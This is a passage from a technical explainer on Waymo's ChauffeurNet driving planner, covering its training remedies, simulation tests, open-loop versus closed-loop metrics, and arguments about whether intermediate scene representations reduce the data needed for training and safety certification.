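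Suppose the network has trained for a while on real recordings. The driver went up the second column and hit nothing, so the copying losses have pushed the probability in the other car's cells down to, say, 0.01 each. The collision loss is then 0.02/16 = 0.00125, and its effect on the network is weak too. The network computes each probability B from a raw score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is B(1 − B). That slope is 0.25 at B = 0.5 and 0.0099 at B = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. So the collision loss has most of its effect early in training, when the network's predictions are still far off.

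Perturbations change this because, when the altered path runs through the other car, the copying losses pull probability into the occupied cells. With a probability of 1 in both cells, the collision loss is 2/16 = 0.125, a hundred times higher than before, and it stays relevant throughout training. Bansal and colleagues point out that the network therefore doesn't need to explore by driving, as it would in reinforcement learning. The shift is at most half a metre along each axis, so these artificial collisions probably come mostly from places where the driver passed close to something.

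### Imitation dropout

In an artificial collision, the copying losses reward the very path that the collision loss penalises. The total is

L = w_imit · Σ L_imit + w_env · Σ L_env

where the first sum covers the five copying losses and the second the five environment losses. With both weights at 1, the contest looks uneven. On the full 400-by-400 picture, driving straight through the parked car on the narrow street covers about 207 of 160,000 pixels, which gives a collision loss of 0.0013. The position loss is 0.69 even when the network gives the right pixel a probability of one half.

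The team tried two ways of reducing the weight of the imitation losses, w_imit, relative to the environment losses. One halved w_imit for every example. The other, imitation dropout, randomly sets w_imit to 0 or 1 for each example, with equal chances. When w_imit is 0, only the environment losses apply. The path loss still penalizes the car for leaving the target path, but no loss constrains its timing, so the network can satisfy both the path loss and the collision loss by stopping short.

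Bansal and colleagues report that dropout produced the better driver, though not in every kind of test. The reason isn't obvious, because w_imit averages 0.5 over many examples under both methods and the total is a weighted sum, so both minimise the same function. The difference must come from the training process, for instance from the extra randomness between batches, or from chance in a small set of tests. Bansal and colleagues list alternatives to imitation dropout as future work.

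### The copycat problem in 2026

Driving policies can still fail by copying the car's current speed. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), an open training recipe for a camera-only driving policy, names this as one of two key challenges. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy can usually predict the driver's next speed from the car's current speed. A policy that relies on this prediction keeps a steady speed and reacts too late when the car in front brakes.

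They control when each input arrives by training in three stages. In the first, the network learns only perception, such as finding boxes and labelling the road. In the second, they attach a planner that receives the car's speed. In the third, they add target points, which mark the route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Unlike past motion dropout, this method does not hide the cue, since the planner has the speed from the start of its own training. Instead, it makes useful information about the scene available before adding an input that the planner might rely on too heavily. The network also receives a camera image from one second earlier, which gives it evidence of motion other than the car's speed.

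The other key challenge is the target points, because a policy can steer towards them without attending to the road. KE:SAI drop each point with a probability of 91% in the third stage, which leaves about 75% of examples with none. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that this shortcut had hidden distribution shift. Their simulated cars had used the points to get back on course after drifting, so when the team reduced this reliance, the cars left their routes more often, although driving scores rose overall.

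*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which driving planners barely changed their plans when researchers severely corrupted the camera images, but reacted strongly to a change in the car's own speed.

The clearest recent test of ChauffeurNet's remedy is a drone study, *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), which trained a policy to imitate expert flights through simulated forests. The policy's typical error on recorded flights was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its missions. Replacing its last command with one from a different moment changed its output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on its measured velocity instead. Training with DAgger produced the first successes, in 21.1% of missions. Further training with random dropout of these inputs, for which Lee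 cites ChauffeurNet as the precedent, did no better and did not stop the copying. Lee trained only one network per recipe, so the small differences between recipes mean little, but the persistent copying is hard to explain by chance.

Some driving researchers have gone back to asking an expert for corrections. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a policy that first learns from recordings and then trains on expert corrections, collected around the moments when the expert takes over rather than at every step. In a simulator, the expert can be a program that knows the true state of the scene, so corrections are easy to get and the policy's mistakes put nobody at risk.

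## What did the tests of ChauffeurNet show?

Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of the network, M0 to M4, to see what each remedy contributed. M0 learns only by copying drivers, with past motion dropout. M1 adds perturbed trajectories to M0's training data, and M2 adds the environment losses to M1. M3 and M4 both start from M2 and put less weight on copying. M3 halves the copying losses for every example, and M4 uses imitation dropout. M4 is the finished ChauffeurNet and the version that drove a real car.

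Most of the evidence comes from closed-loop tests in simulation. The simulator first replays eight seconds of a scene so that the drawing can show the car's past motion, and then the network takes over. A vehicle simulator carries out the controller's commands, the renderer redraws the scene from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats until the scene ends.

The team first tested easy scenes with stop signs, red lights, and lane following on straight and curved roads, 20 of each kind. All five versions did well, including M0. The team then ran three harder situations 20 times each, chosen because they "highlight the differences between these models".

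### Three harder situations

Bansal and colleagues give the results as percentages. The table converts them to numbers of runs out of 20.

| Version | Parked car: passed / hit it / got stuck | Displaced start: recovered | Slow car: slowed / hit it / got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (copying) | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1 (adds perturbations) | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2 (adds environment losses) | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
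| M3 (M2 with copying losses halved) | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| M4 (M2 with imitation dropout) | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

The team tested the parked-car scenario in 20 runs, using five starting speeds at each of four places on straight and curved two-way streets. Every version except M4 hit the parked car about half the time. M4 steered around it and returned to the middle of the lane in 18 runs and collided in the other two. Bansal and colleagues warn against treating those two collisions as a measure of M4's safety, because in some of the fastest runs there may not have been time to get around the car. They could have run Waymo's existing planner through the same scenes to find out how many were passable, but they report no such test.

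If M3 and M4 were equally good and the runs were independent, a gap as wide as 18 against 11 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The runs aren't independent, because they share four streets, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 3% figure implies.

The displaced-start test put the car on the approach to a bend, off the lane centre and misaligned with the lane by varying amounts. M0 never recovered. M1 and M2 recovered in the ten runs with lower starting speeds and failed in the ten faster ones, while M3 and M4 recovered every time. Bansal and colleagues do not give the size of the displacements, so it is unclear whether any exceeded the half metre covered by the perturbed training examples.

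In the slow-car test, the car came up behind a slower one on a straight road. M0 never hit the slower car, but in five runs it braked to a standstill and stayed there. M3 handled all 20 runs. In the two runs with the greatest difference in speed, M4 tried to go around the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road. These are probably the two runs that the results list as stuck. M4 may have overgeneralized the right response to a parked car, which is to steer around it.

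Over all 60 runs, M4 succeeded in 55 and M3 in 51, so the case for M4 over M3 rests on the parked car.

### What each remedy contributed

Perturbations made the largest difference. M0, trained without them, succeeded in 19 of the 60 runs, while M1, trained with them, succeeded in 40. Both had the same network design and copying losses. This comparison supports the lesson Guan and colleagues draw from ChauffeurNet in their survey, that robustness depends on how training represents recovery as well as on network design.

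The environment losses alone brought no measurable improvement. M2 succeeded in 37 runs, three fewer than M1, and did not beat M1 in any of the three situations. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that the experiments emphasize the importance of each change, which overstates the importance of this one. They credit M4's success with the parked car to the collision loss and the perturbations, but M2 and M3 also had both and hit the car 12 and 9 times.

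The environment losses seem to help only when the copying losses are weaker. This may be because the collision loss is so much smaller than the position loss, but then halving the copying losses should not have mattered much either. Yet M3, which halved them, recovered from all 20 displaced starts, while M2 recovered from 10. Bansal and colleagues explain this only by saying that M3 and M4 put more emphasis on the "imagination losses", presumably a slip for environment losses.

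No version combines environment losses with unperturbed data. Imitation dropout would make little sense without environment losses, since the network would then learn nothing from an example with no copying loss. The experiments therefore don't show how much of M4's success each remedy would bring in a different combination.

### Removing stop signs and cars from the drawing

A network can stop at the right place for the wrong reason, for instance because the cars in front stopped. To check for this, the team ran M4 on 20 scenes with and without the stop signs drawn in, and on 20 scenes with and without the other vehicles. M4 behaved correctly in all of them. In the examples that Waymo published, the car comes to a full stop at a stop sign, but not when the sign is left out of the drawing. It waits behind stopped vehicles and drives on when the team removes them. It also stops for a light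 changing from yellow to red instead of following the cars ahead.

This is direct evidence that the drawn sign caused the stop, and it is stronger than a good score on recorded driving would be. The team ran the check only on M4, however, so it doesn't show whether M0 had learned the same thing or whether a network without past motion dropout would have failed. Waymo also cautioned that deep learning finds correlations and arguably cannot build a causal model of driving without testing counterfactuals in simulation.

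### Recorded drives and a real car

The team also had M4 drive a simulated car through recordings of real traffic that it had not trained on. The other road users and the traffic lights did exactly what they had done in the recording, so the road users could not react to M4's car. Bansal and colleagues present the results as videos, which show M4 coping with several moving road users at once, but they give no count of successes and failures.

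For the drives on the private test track, the team replaced the planner in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with M4. Videos show the van following a curved lane, stopping at stop signs and making turns. According to Bansal and colleagues, it reproduced the behaviour seen in simulation and drove for long periods without leaving its path. They do not report the distances, the number of runs or how often a person had to step in. In the December 2018 abstract they described the model as driving a car "in the real world", but they changed this to "at our test facility" for the 2019 conference version.

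Unlike simulation, the track drives showed that M4 could plan in time using scene descriptions from a live perception system, and that a real vehicle could follow its plans. The accounts of these drives mention stop signs and turns, but no pedestrians or dense traffic.

### Closer to the driver, but worse at driving

Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of recorded driving. M0's planned positions were closer to the driver's than M4's were, although M0 had driven far worse in the closed-loop tests.

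Differences in training explain much of this. M0 was trained only to stay close to the driver, which is what the test measures, while M4 had no imitation loss on about half of its training examples. Every test example also started from the driver's own position, so the test didn't measure M4's ability to recover from a bad one.

Suppose one network always plans a path that ends 10 centimetres too far to the right, and another always ends 30 centimetres short because it brakes slightly early. The first network scores better on the open-loop test. But if it has never learned to correct an offset, and the car carries out each plan in full, the car is a metre off course after ten plans, while the second network's car is only a little late.

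In a second open-loop test, which used perturbed examples, M0 made larger errors than M1 because M0's paths did not lead back to the driver's. An open-loop test can therefore expose M0's weakness if it includes such examples. This test favoured M1, though, because part of M1's training data was also perturbed.

Later work on systems that drive from sensor data found the same mismatch. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven systems that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop, with the closed-loop tests run in the CARLA simulator. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score. The seven pairs of numbers they print give a weaker correlation, about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance error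 and the second-lowest driving score.

Open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better when they score something other than distance. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a four-second trajectory on collisions, staying in the drivable area, closeness to a collision, comfort and progress. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collision avoidance alone. One system, SafeDrive, was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues explain that it drove too cautiously and was penalized for slowness. The sample is small, and the systems differ in sensors and network size as well as in planning method.

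Open-loop results can also be a good guide when networks differ only in scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, describes a series of planners built from one family of models with increasing amounts of training computation. Closed-loop failures η fell with computation C along a curve of the form

η(C) = aCᵇ + K

where b is negative and K is a number of failures that more computation does not remove. Open-loop measures followed the same kind of curve. M0 and M4 differ in what their training rewarded, and with that kind of difference a smaller distance error need not mean better driving.

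### Where M4 still failed

Bansal and colleagues list several faults that remained:

- M4 could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, which they put down to too few training examples.
- It occasionally got stuck when edging past something at low speed.
- It sometimes planned a turn too wide for the car to complete.
- In rare situations it could be too aggressive, for example when it tried to pass a slow-moving vehicle.
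- It had trouble merging at T-junctions and turning from fast roads, because of the limited range of the drawing.

At a T-junction, a car waiting at the end of the side street faces the main road, so traffic approaches from its left and right, where the drawing extends only 40 metres. A car approaching at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 2.9 seconds.

Suppose the main road is 7 metres wide, and the waiting car is 5 metres long and stops 3 metres short of it. To drive straight across, as at a crossroads, the car must travel 15 metres before its rear is clear. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a handbook for road designers, gives an average acceleration of 1.46 metres per second squared for cars turning at junctions like this. From a standstill, the crossing then takes

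√(2 × 15 / 1.46) = 4.5 seconds

In that time the approaching car covers 63 metres. If it was just outside the drawing when the network decided to go, it reaches the junction more than a second and a half before the road is clear.

Road designers allow more time than this. The handbook allows a passenger car 6.5 seconds to cross or turn right and 7.5 seconds to turn left, and a driver should be able to see as far as traffic on the main road travels in that time. At 50 kilometres per hour, that is 90 metres for crossing or turning right and 104 metres for turning left. A 40-metre view is enough for a left turn only if main-road traffic moves at 19 kilometres per hour or less. TxDOT's *13.5.2 Case B-Intersections with stop control on the minor road*, part of the Texas transportation department's road design manual, has the same times and adds half a second for each extra lane that a left-turning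 car must cross.

Pulling out with a 40-metre view would not always cause a crash, because drivers on the main road usually slow down for a turning car. The National Academies put their average deceleration at 0.68 metres per second squared. Stopping from 50 kilometres per hour within 40 metres requires at least 2.4 metres per second squared, even if the driver reacts instantly.

The view is also short to the rear, extending only 16 metres behind the car. Where traffic keeps right, a car turning left joins vehicles coming from its right, which are behind it once it has turned. The two-second plan may add to the difficulty, although Bansal and colleagues blame only the range of the view. A car accelerating from rest at 1.46 metres per second squared moves 2.9 metres in two seconds, so the planned path would end before the car had entered the main road in the example above.

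### Limits of the evidence

The team chose the three harder situations because the five versions perform differently in them. That is a sensible way to compare remedies, but the situations cover a small part of driving, so the results don't show how often M4 would fail in ordinary traffic. Even the comparisons are coarse, because each situation had only 20 runs. With the slow car, M3 succeeded in all 20 runs and M4 in 17, a difference that chance could explain.

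Bansal and colleagues wrote that the model was "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches", but gave no figures for the gap. Waymo called the bar for replacing its own planner "incredibly high". That planner combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and Waymo had refined it over 10 million miles on public roads and billions of miles in simulation. Waymo suggested using parts of a fully learned system in the existing planner, or to control more realistic simulated road users for testing it.

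The experiments did not test the choice of a mid-level representation. All five versions received the same drawings and output the same kind of trajectory, so the differences between them come from training. Bansal and colleagues did not train a network on camera or lidar data for comparison, and they list a comparison with end-to-end approaches as future work. They also did not vary the amount of training data. M0's failures show that about 60 days of driving was too little for plain copying even with a mid-level representation, but the tests did not measure how much more a network using raw sensor data would have needed.

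## Does an intermediate representation reduce the data needed?

Bansal and colleagues gave ChauffeurNet mid-level input and output "to reduce sample complexity", the number of examples a network needs to reach a given level of performance. A network that drives from camera images has to learn to recognize a car in rain, at dusk and half hidden behind a van, as well as how to respond to it. ChauffeurNet receives the car as a rectangle, so it only has to learn how to respond.

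An intermediate representation could plausibly reduce the data needed, but ChauffeurNet did not measure the saving. Its 60 days of driving data cover only the planner. A learned perception system needs its own training data, which would offset part of any saving.

### Certifying a rare failure

The main theoretical argument comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares a system trained as a whole with one built from parts that each have a clear meaning, such as a camera-based vehicle detector.

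They first consider how much data it takes to test an existing system. Suppose it fails on either ε or 2ε of inputs, and a tester has to find out which. At a rate of 2ε, the first failure appears after 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples than that, the tester will probably see no failure in either case. Certifying a failure rate of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a billion for a rate of one in a billion. They expect training such a system to take several orders of magnitude more, but they don't prove that.

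The calculation changes if a crash requires several things to go wrong together. The camera misses a vehicle, say, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_T, and let g be the event that all of them happen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call z₁ c-approximately independent of z₂ if

P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c · P(z₁)

The left side is the probability of z₁ in cases where z₂ has happened. With c = 1, z₂ makes z₁ no more likely, and with c = 2 it makes z₁ at most twice as likely. If each event is c-approximately independent of all the earlier ones together, then

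P(g) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

In their example, three parts each fail once in a million and c is 1.1. The bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 in 10¹⁸.

Their lemma gives the number of examples this takes. If a part gets through m random examples without a failure, its failure rate is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. To be 95% sure about three parts at once, replace 1/δ with 3/0.05 = 60:

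m = 4 × ln 60 / 10⁻⁶ = 16.4 million examples

The same examples can serve all three parts, provided that each one has a label for each part. Certifying the joint rate directly, with the same lemma and the same confidence, takes 4 × ln 20 / (1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 9 × 10¹⁸ examples. That is about 550 billion times as many. At five examples a second, the comparison is 38 days of driving against 57 billion years. (Both figures flatter the tester, because the lemma assumes independent examples and two scenes a fifth of a second apart are nearly the same scene.)

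The saving is also large for more ordinary targets than one failure in 10¹⁸, a rate lower than anyone needs. For a joint failure rate of one in a billion, each of the three parts can fail about once in 1,100 examples. Demonstrating those rates takes about 18,000 examples instead of 12 billion.

### When parts fail together

All of this depends on c being close to 1, and fog is the obvious problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that fog lowers the contrast of camera images, shortens lidar's range and thins out its points. Radar copes much better, so a camera and a radar are a safer pair in fog than a camera and a lidar. Radar has its own weaknesses, including dirt on its cover, but dirt affects the other sensors too.

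Suppose that one example in a thousand comes from dense fog, and that half of each part's failures happen there. Each part still fails once in a million overall, but in fog it fails once in 2,000. Even if the three parts fail independently of one another within the fog, the probability that all three fail together is about

0.001 × (1/2,000)³ = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³

That is about 94,000 times the bound in the example, and c would have to be 500 instead of 1.1. Three parts are still far better than one here. But testing each part separately would give the same result with or without the fog effect, so it can't show which joint rate is correct.

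Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend one of their independence assumptions by arguing that a detector is less likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, because dangerous vehicles are close and because unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. This is reasonable for most traffic, but an overturned lorry lying across the lane is both unusual and directly ahead.

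Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out what happens when the failures of two networks have a correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always fail together:

p_system ≈ ρ · p_part + p_part²

If each network fails once in a million and ρ is 0.01, both fail together about once in 100 million, instead of once in a trillion if their failures were independent. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing by a factor of about 100 instead of a million. To get nearly the full saving, ρ has to be about as small as p_part.

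Showing that ρ is that small takes about z²/p_system examples, where z is about 2 to 4, depending on the confidence required. Certifying the whole system directly takes roughly the same number, so the tester saves data only by assuming independence without checking it.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had learned from separate ones. Changing the design or the starting weights of one network made almost no difference. Giving the networks views of an object from different directions lowered the correlation more, but not nearly enough. These are toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two networks that read the same picture, so the measurements can't be used to estimate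 the correlation in a car. But they show that training two networks separately doesn't make their failures independent.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how splitting a safety target between redundant channels can reduce the testing needed, but this split requires an analysis of whether the channels are independent. One of the models the paper discusses, the beta-binomial, allows for dependent sensor errors.

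### Failures when every part works

The 2016 argument bounds the failure rate of the whole system by

P(system fails) ≤ 2 · Σⱼ P(gⱼ) + P(system fails | every part works)

Each gⱼ is the failure of one module, such as the one that prevents collisions with vehicles or the one that protects pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the last term, which covers failures such as a tyre suddenly exploding, is close to zero.

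A car that detects everything correctly can still make a bad decision, such as pulling out too early or misjudging whether an oncoming driver will give way. In ChauffeurNet's tests, the network trained only by copying hit a parked car in half of its runs, although the car was in the drawing. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that accident risk in a model of junctions depended mainly on the driving policy's failure rate and hardly at all on most other settings. This is partly because the model assumes that perception rarely fails, but perception would also rarely fail if the 2016 argument is right.

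If we count bad decisions as failures of another module, with its own gⱼ, the product bound helps only if a bad decision requires several separate failures. In a mid-to-mid system like ChauffeurNet, one network chooses the path. Unless something else checks its plans, certifying that network takes on the order of 1/ε examples, as it would for an end-to-end system. The argument therefore works well for redundant perception but is much weaker for a learned planner that uses its output.

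### Learning from rare cases

ChauffeurNet addresses how to train a system, which is a different task from certifying it. Two experiments from 2017 suggest that it helps to train each part of a system on its own targets.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, gave a network several small pictures, each with a line that sloped up or down. The network had to say whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One version learned only from the final answer, and another also learned from the slope of each line. The first learned much more slowly, even with eight times as many training steps, and made no progress at all when each example contained enough pictures. They showed that this happens because the final answer gives a noisier and less informative signal about how to adjust the network.

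In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) stacked extra modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits and trained the whole stack together. With two extra modules, three runs in ten learned to recognise all the digits. With three, one run in ten did, and with four, learning failed entirely.

Both tasks allow little error. In the odd-or-even task, one wrong slope flips the answer, so a network that gets every other slope right still answers incorrectly. Driving allows more error, and networks such as NVIDIA's from 2016 learned to steer from images alone.

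In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye returned to the subject in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Their argument about rare situations rests on two properties of driving data. Several actions are often acceptable, but a recording shows only the one the driver took. Most driving is also routine, and each unusual situation appears only a few times.

Their model is a small network that sees one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are of a common type, and the correct label for these is a coin flip. The rest belong to many rare types, each with a fixed label. If a rare type appears with probability p, then T training steps push the network in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT. The coin-flip examples push it at random. These pushes mostly cancel out, but they leave a residue of about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input.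 The ratio of signal to noise is p√(Td), so learning the rare type takes

T ≳ 1/(d · p²)

For a type that appears once in a million examples, with d = 1,000, that is a billion steps. By then the network has trained on about a thousand examples of the type.

The next step is to assume that the rare types follow a Zipf distribution, with the type of rank i having probability proportional to i^(−β). The smaller β is, the more of the data lies in very rare types. With β = 1.25, the error falls only as T^(−0.1). They also quote an exponent of at most 0.1 for large language models. At a rate of T^(−0.1), cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% takes 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as much data.

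The figure of 10²⁰ uses an exponent from language models and a β chosen to match that exponent, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for driving. The 2025 driving measurements described below give an exponent of about 0.4, at which the same improvement takes 10⁵ times as much data, if the error can fall that far at all. But those measurements average over mostly routine driving, so they are weak evidence about the rare cases the essay is about.

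The essay gives some support to intermediate representations. A parked car has one correct box, while the choice between waiting behind it and passing it may have two acceptable answers, so training perception on boxes keeps that ambiguity out of perception. But ChauffeurNet's planner learns from recorded choices, like an end-to-end system, so it faces the same ambiguity and the same shortage of rare cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work". They object to relying on more data alone.

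### What the labels cost

The strongest reply is that training examples for an end-to-end system are easier to obtain. Such a system needs no labels for its parts, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledged in 2016. It trains on the path the driver took, which the car records anyway.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one image for perception takes 5 minutes for drawing boxes and up to 90 minutes for marking every pixel, which cost between €0.78 and €22.50 at 2019 German wages. Labelling the 16.4 million examples from the calculation above by hand would cost between €13 million and €370 million. A method that needs ten times as many examples can still be cheaper if its examples are nearly free.

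Automatic labelling, such as the offline system behind the nuPlan dataset, narrows the gap for training. It is less useful for certification, because the test records no failure when the labelling system and the car's own perception system both miss the same pedestrian.

### Experiments that measured the saving

The most direct measurement is in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (2019). Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun trained networks to steer a car through the city in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by copying the game's autopilot, while a separate controller held the speed at 25 miles per hour. The standard training set was 100,000 frames, or 3.5 hours of driving, and the test routes were in parts of the city that were not in the training data.

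They compared three kinds of network:

- One received only the camera image.
- One also received the true intermediate representations from the game: object outlines and classes, depth, motion and surface colour.
- One predicted these representations from the image with a network trained for the purpose, and then used its own predictions.

The true representations roughly doubled the success rate. Predicted ones were less accurate but still helped significantly. To separate the effect of the labels from that of network size, Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with the same structure as the predicting one, but without the labels. It needed about ten times as much driving data to match the network trained with labels.

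All the networks had success rates of 97% to 100% in the city on routes they had trained on, so the data saving came from better driving in new places. An image-only network can fit its training streets by using details that don't carry over to other streets. Object outlines and depth helped most, while motion and surface colour helped less.

This is good evidence for a saving at a small scale, but the set-up differs importantly from ChauffeurNet's. The network received pictures from the car's own viewpoint in addition to the camera image, whereas ChauffeurNet receives a drawing in place of the image. The tenfold figure also leaves out the labels used to train the network that predicts the representations, which the game engine supplied automatically.

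Zhou and colleagues cite independent support from indoor navigation, including *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (2018). In that work too, robots with intermediate representations trained faster and generalised better. It also argues that no single visual feature is best for every task, so a designer who picks the wrong representation may not reduce the data needed.

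### Very large datasets

A tenfold reduction in the data needed matters a lot to a company with 3.5 hours of data, and perhaps much less to one with hundreds of thousands of hours. Two studies from 2025 measured how driving improves with scale.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an NVIDIA network that maps camera images to a three-second trajectory, without tracking or mapping in between. Their training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured the distance between the planned and the actual position after three seconds, and fitted the curve

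error = ε∞ + β · xᶜ

where x is the number of hours, c came out at about −0.4, and ε∞ is a floor that no amount of data removes. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The fitted floor lies only about 7% lower than that, so further gains are expensive. By their estimate, a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

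When the network's image-processing part had 24.3 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, about 3,000 hours of data were enough to match the smaller network's result at 8,192 hours, a saving of 63%. Researchers measuring the saving from an intermediate representation have to control for network size, because an image-only network that is too small makes learning from images alone seem to need more data than it does.

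Naumann and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in simulation on two motorway stretches with little traffic. The car drove farther before leaving the road as training data increased to 256 hours, but the distance then levelled off at around one kilometre. They attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift, which also hampered the version of ChauffeurNet trained only to imitate.

Waymo's report, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving, about 310 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. Its planners are mid-to-mid policies, which take boxes, road lines and traffic-light states as lists of numbers and return a trajectory. They still needed a lot of data despite this mid-level input. At the same training computation, the best planner was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more examples for its size. Waymo's researchers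 suspect this is because common situations such as driving straight dominate the recordings, so a planner needs many recordings to learn less common situations. According to their fit, a planner trained with ten times the computation should have a network about 4.3 times larger and 2.8 times as much data.

Closed-loop failures kept falling as Waymo's planners grew, while NVIDIA's camera-based network stopped improving. This doesn't show that mid-level input scales better, because neither study trained the same planner on both kinds of input. Waymo also had about 55 times as much data, a different network design and a different simulator, and its planner chose each plan from 128 candidates.

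Datasets this large make it less important to reduce the number of examples of ordinary driving a network needs. A company with 447,000 hours can train a network that needs ten times as many hours as ChauffeurNet had. This reasoning doesn't extend to rare events, because the dataset covers 5.6 million miles, or about 9 million kilometres, and Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that an average driver in Germany causes a fatal accident at most once in 250 million kilometres.

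The Waymo results also hint that the scene description itself limits learning at this scale. The training error levelled off towards a floor, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* lists the planner's basic set of scene features among the likely causes, along with the limited size of the dataset and the overlap between examples. It leaves open whether richer visual input or end-to-end training would make better use of the data.

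The same report describes one way a scene description does reduce the data needed. The description records the path of every nearby vehicle, so each vehicle can serve as an example of driving. Waymo trained planners only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on predicting the path of its own car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of Waymo's own human driving. A camera-based policy can't use these examples so directly, because no recording shows the scene from the other driver's seat. The ratio may be worse for data from elsewhere, since all the vehicles Waymo observed were close to its own cars.

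## How does an intermediate representation help with simulation and training?

Recorded driving contains few near misses and almost no crashes, however many hours a company records. A simulator can produce both on demand, and it needs far less computation when the planner's input is boxes and lanes rather than camera images.

### Why a drawn scene is cheap to simulate

After each step of a closed-loop simulation, the planner needs a new input. ChauffeurNet's renderer redraws the diagram from the car's new position in 8 milliseconds. A planner that reads sensor data needs an image from every camera and a lidar scan, all from a position where a real car may never have been. The simulator has to produce the lighting, the reflections, and the side of a parked car that the recording never showed.

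An intermediate representation let Bansal and colleagues test a network in closed-loop simulation before putting it in a car, and train the same network on simulated crashes. They used closed-loop simulation only for testing, and expected that manoeuvres such as merging would need reinforcement learning.

The saving comes from leaving out perception, so this kind of simulation doesn't test it.

### From a simulator to a real vehicle

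Simulated images look different from real ones, so a network trained on simulated pixels may fail on a real road. Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, avoided this by using one network to label the parts of the camera image and giving the driving policy only those labels. For the real vehicle, they replaced the labelling network with one trained on real images and left the policy unchanged. They also separated the policy from the details of the vehicle's dynamics.

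The policy drove a one-fifth-scale robotic truck in varied conditions on two continents without further training. A small truck faces few of the dangers of city traffic, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety. But it shows that a policy can move from a simulator to a real vehicle if its input representation stays the same.

### Adding rewards to imitation

Waymo researchers later took up the reinforcement learning that the ChauffeurNet team had left out. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy that reads vehicle states, road points, traffic lights and a route goal. It looks for the policy π that maximises

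E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E_D[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected total reward R when the policy drives in the simulator, where s is the situation and a is the action. The factor γ makes later rewards count less. The second term measures imitation and is higher when the policy gives the recorded driver's actions a higher probability. D is the recorded data, and λ sets the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but only the reward guides it in situations far from any recording.

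The reward can be simple because imitation teaches most of the driving:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is how far the car is beyond the road edge (negative when it is on the road). The clip function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that passes 0.4 metres from a parked vehicle and is 2 metres inside the road edge gets −0.6. A car on the edge with nothing near it gets −1. ChauffeurNet's environment losses penalised similar things, but its network was not trained on the results of its own driving.

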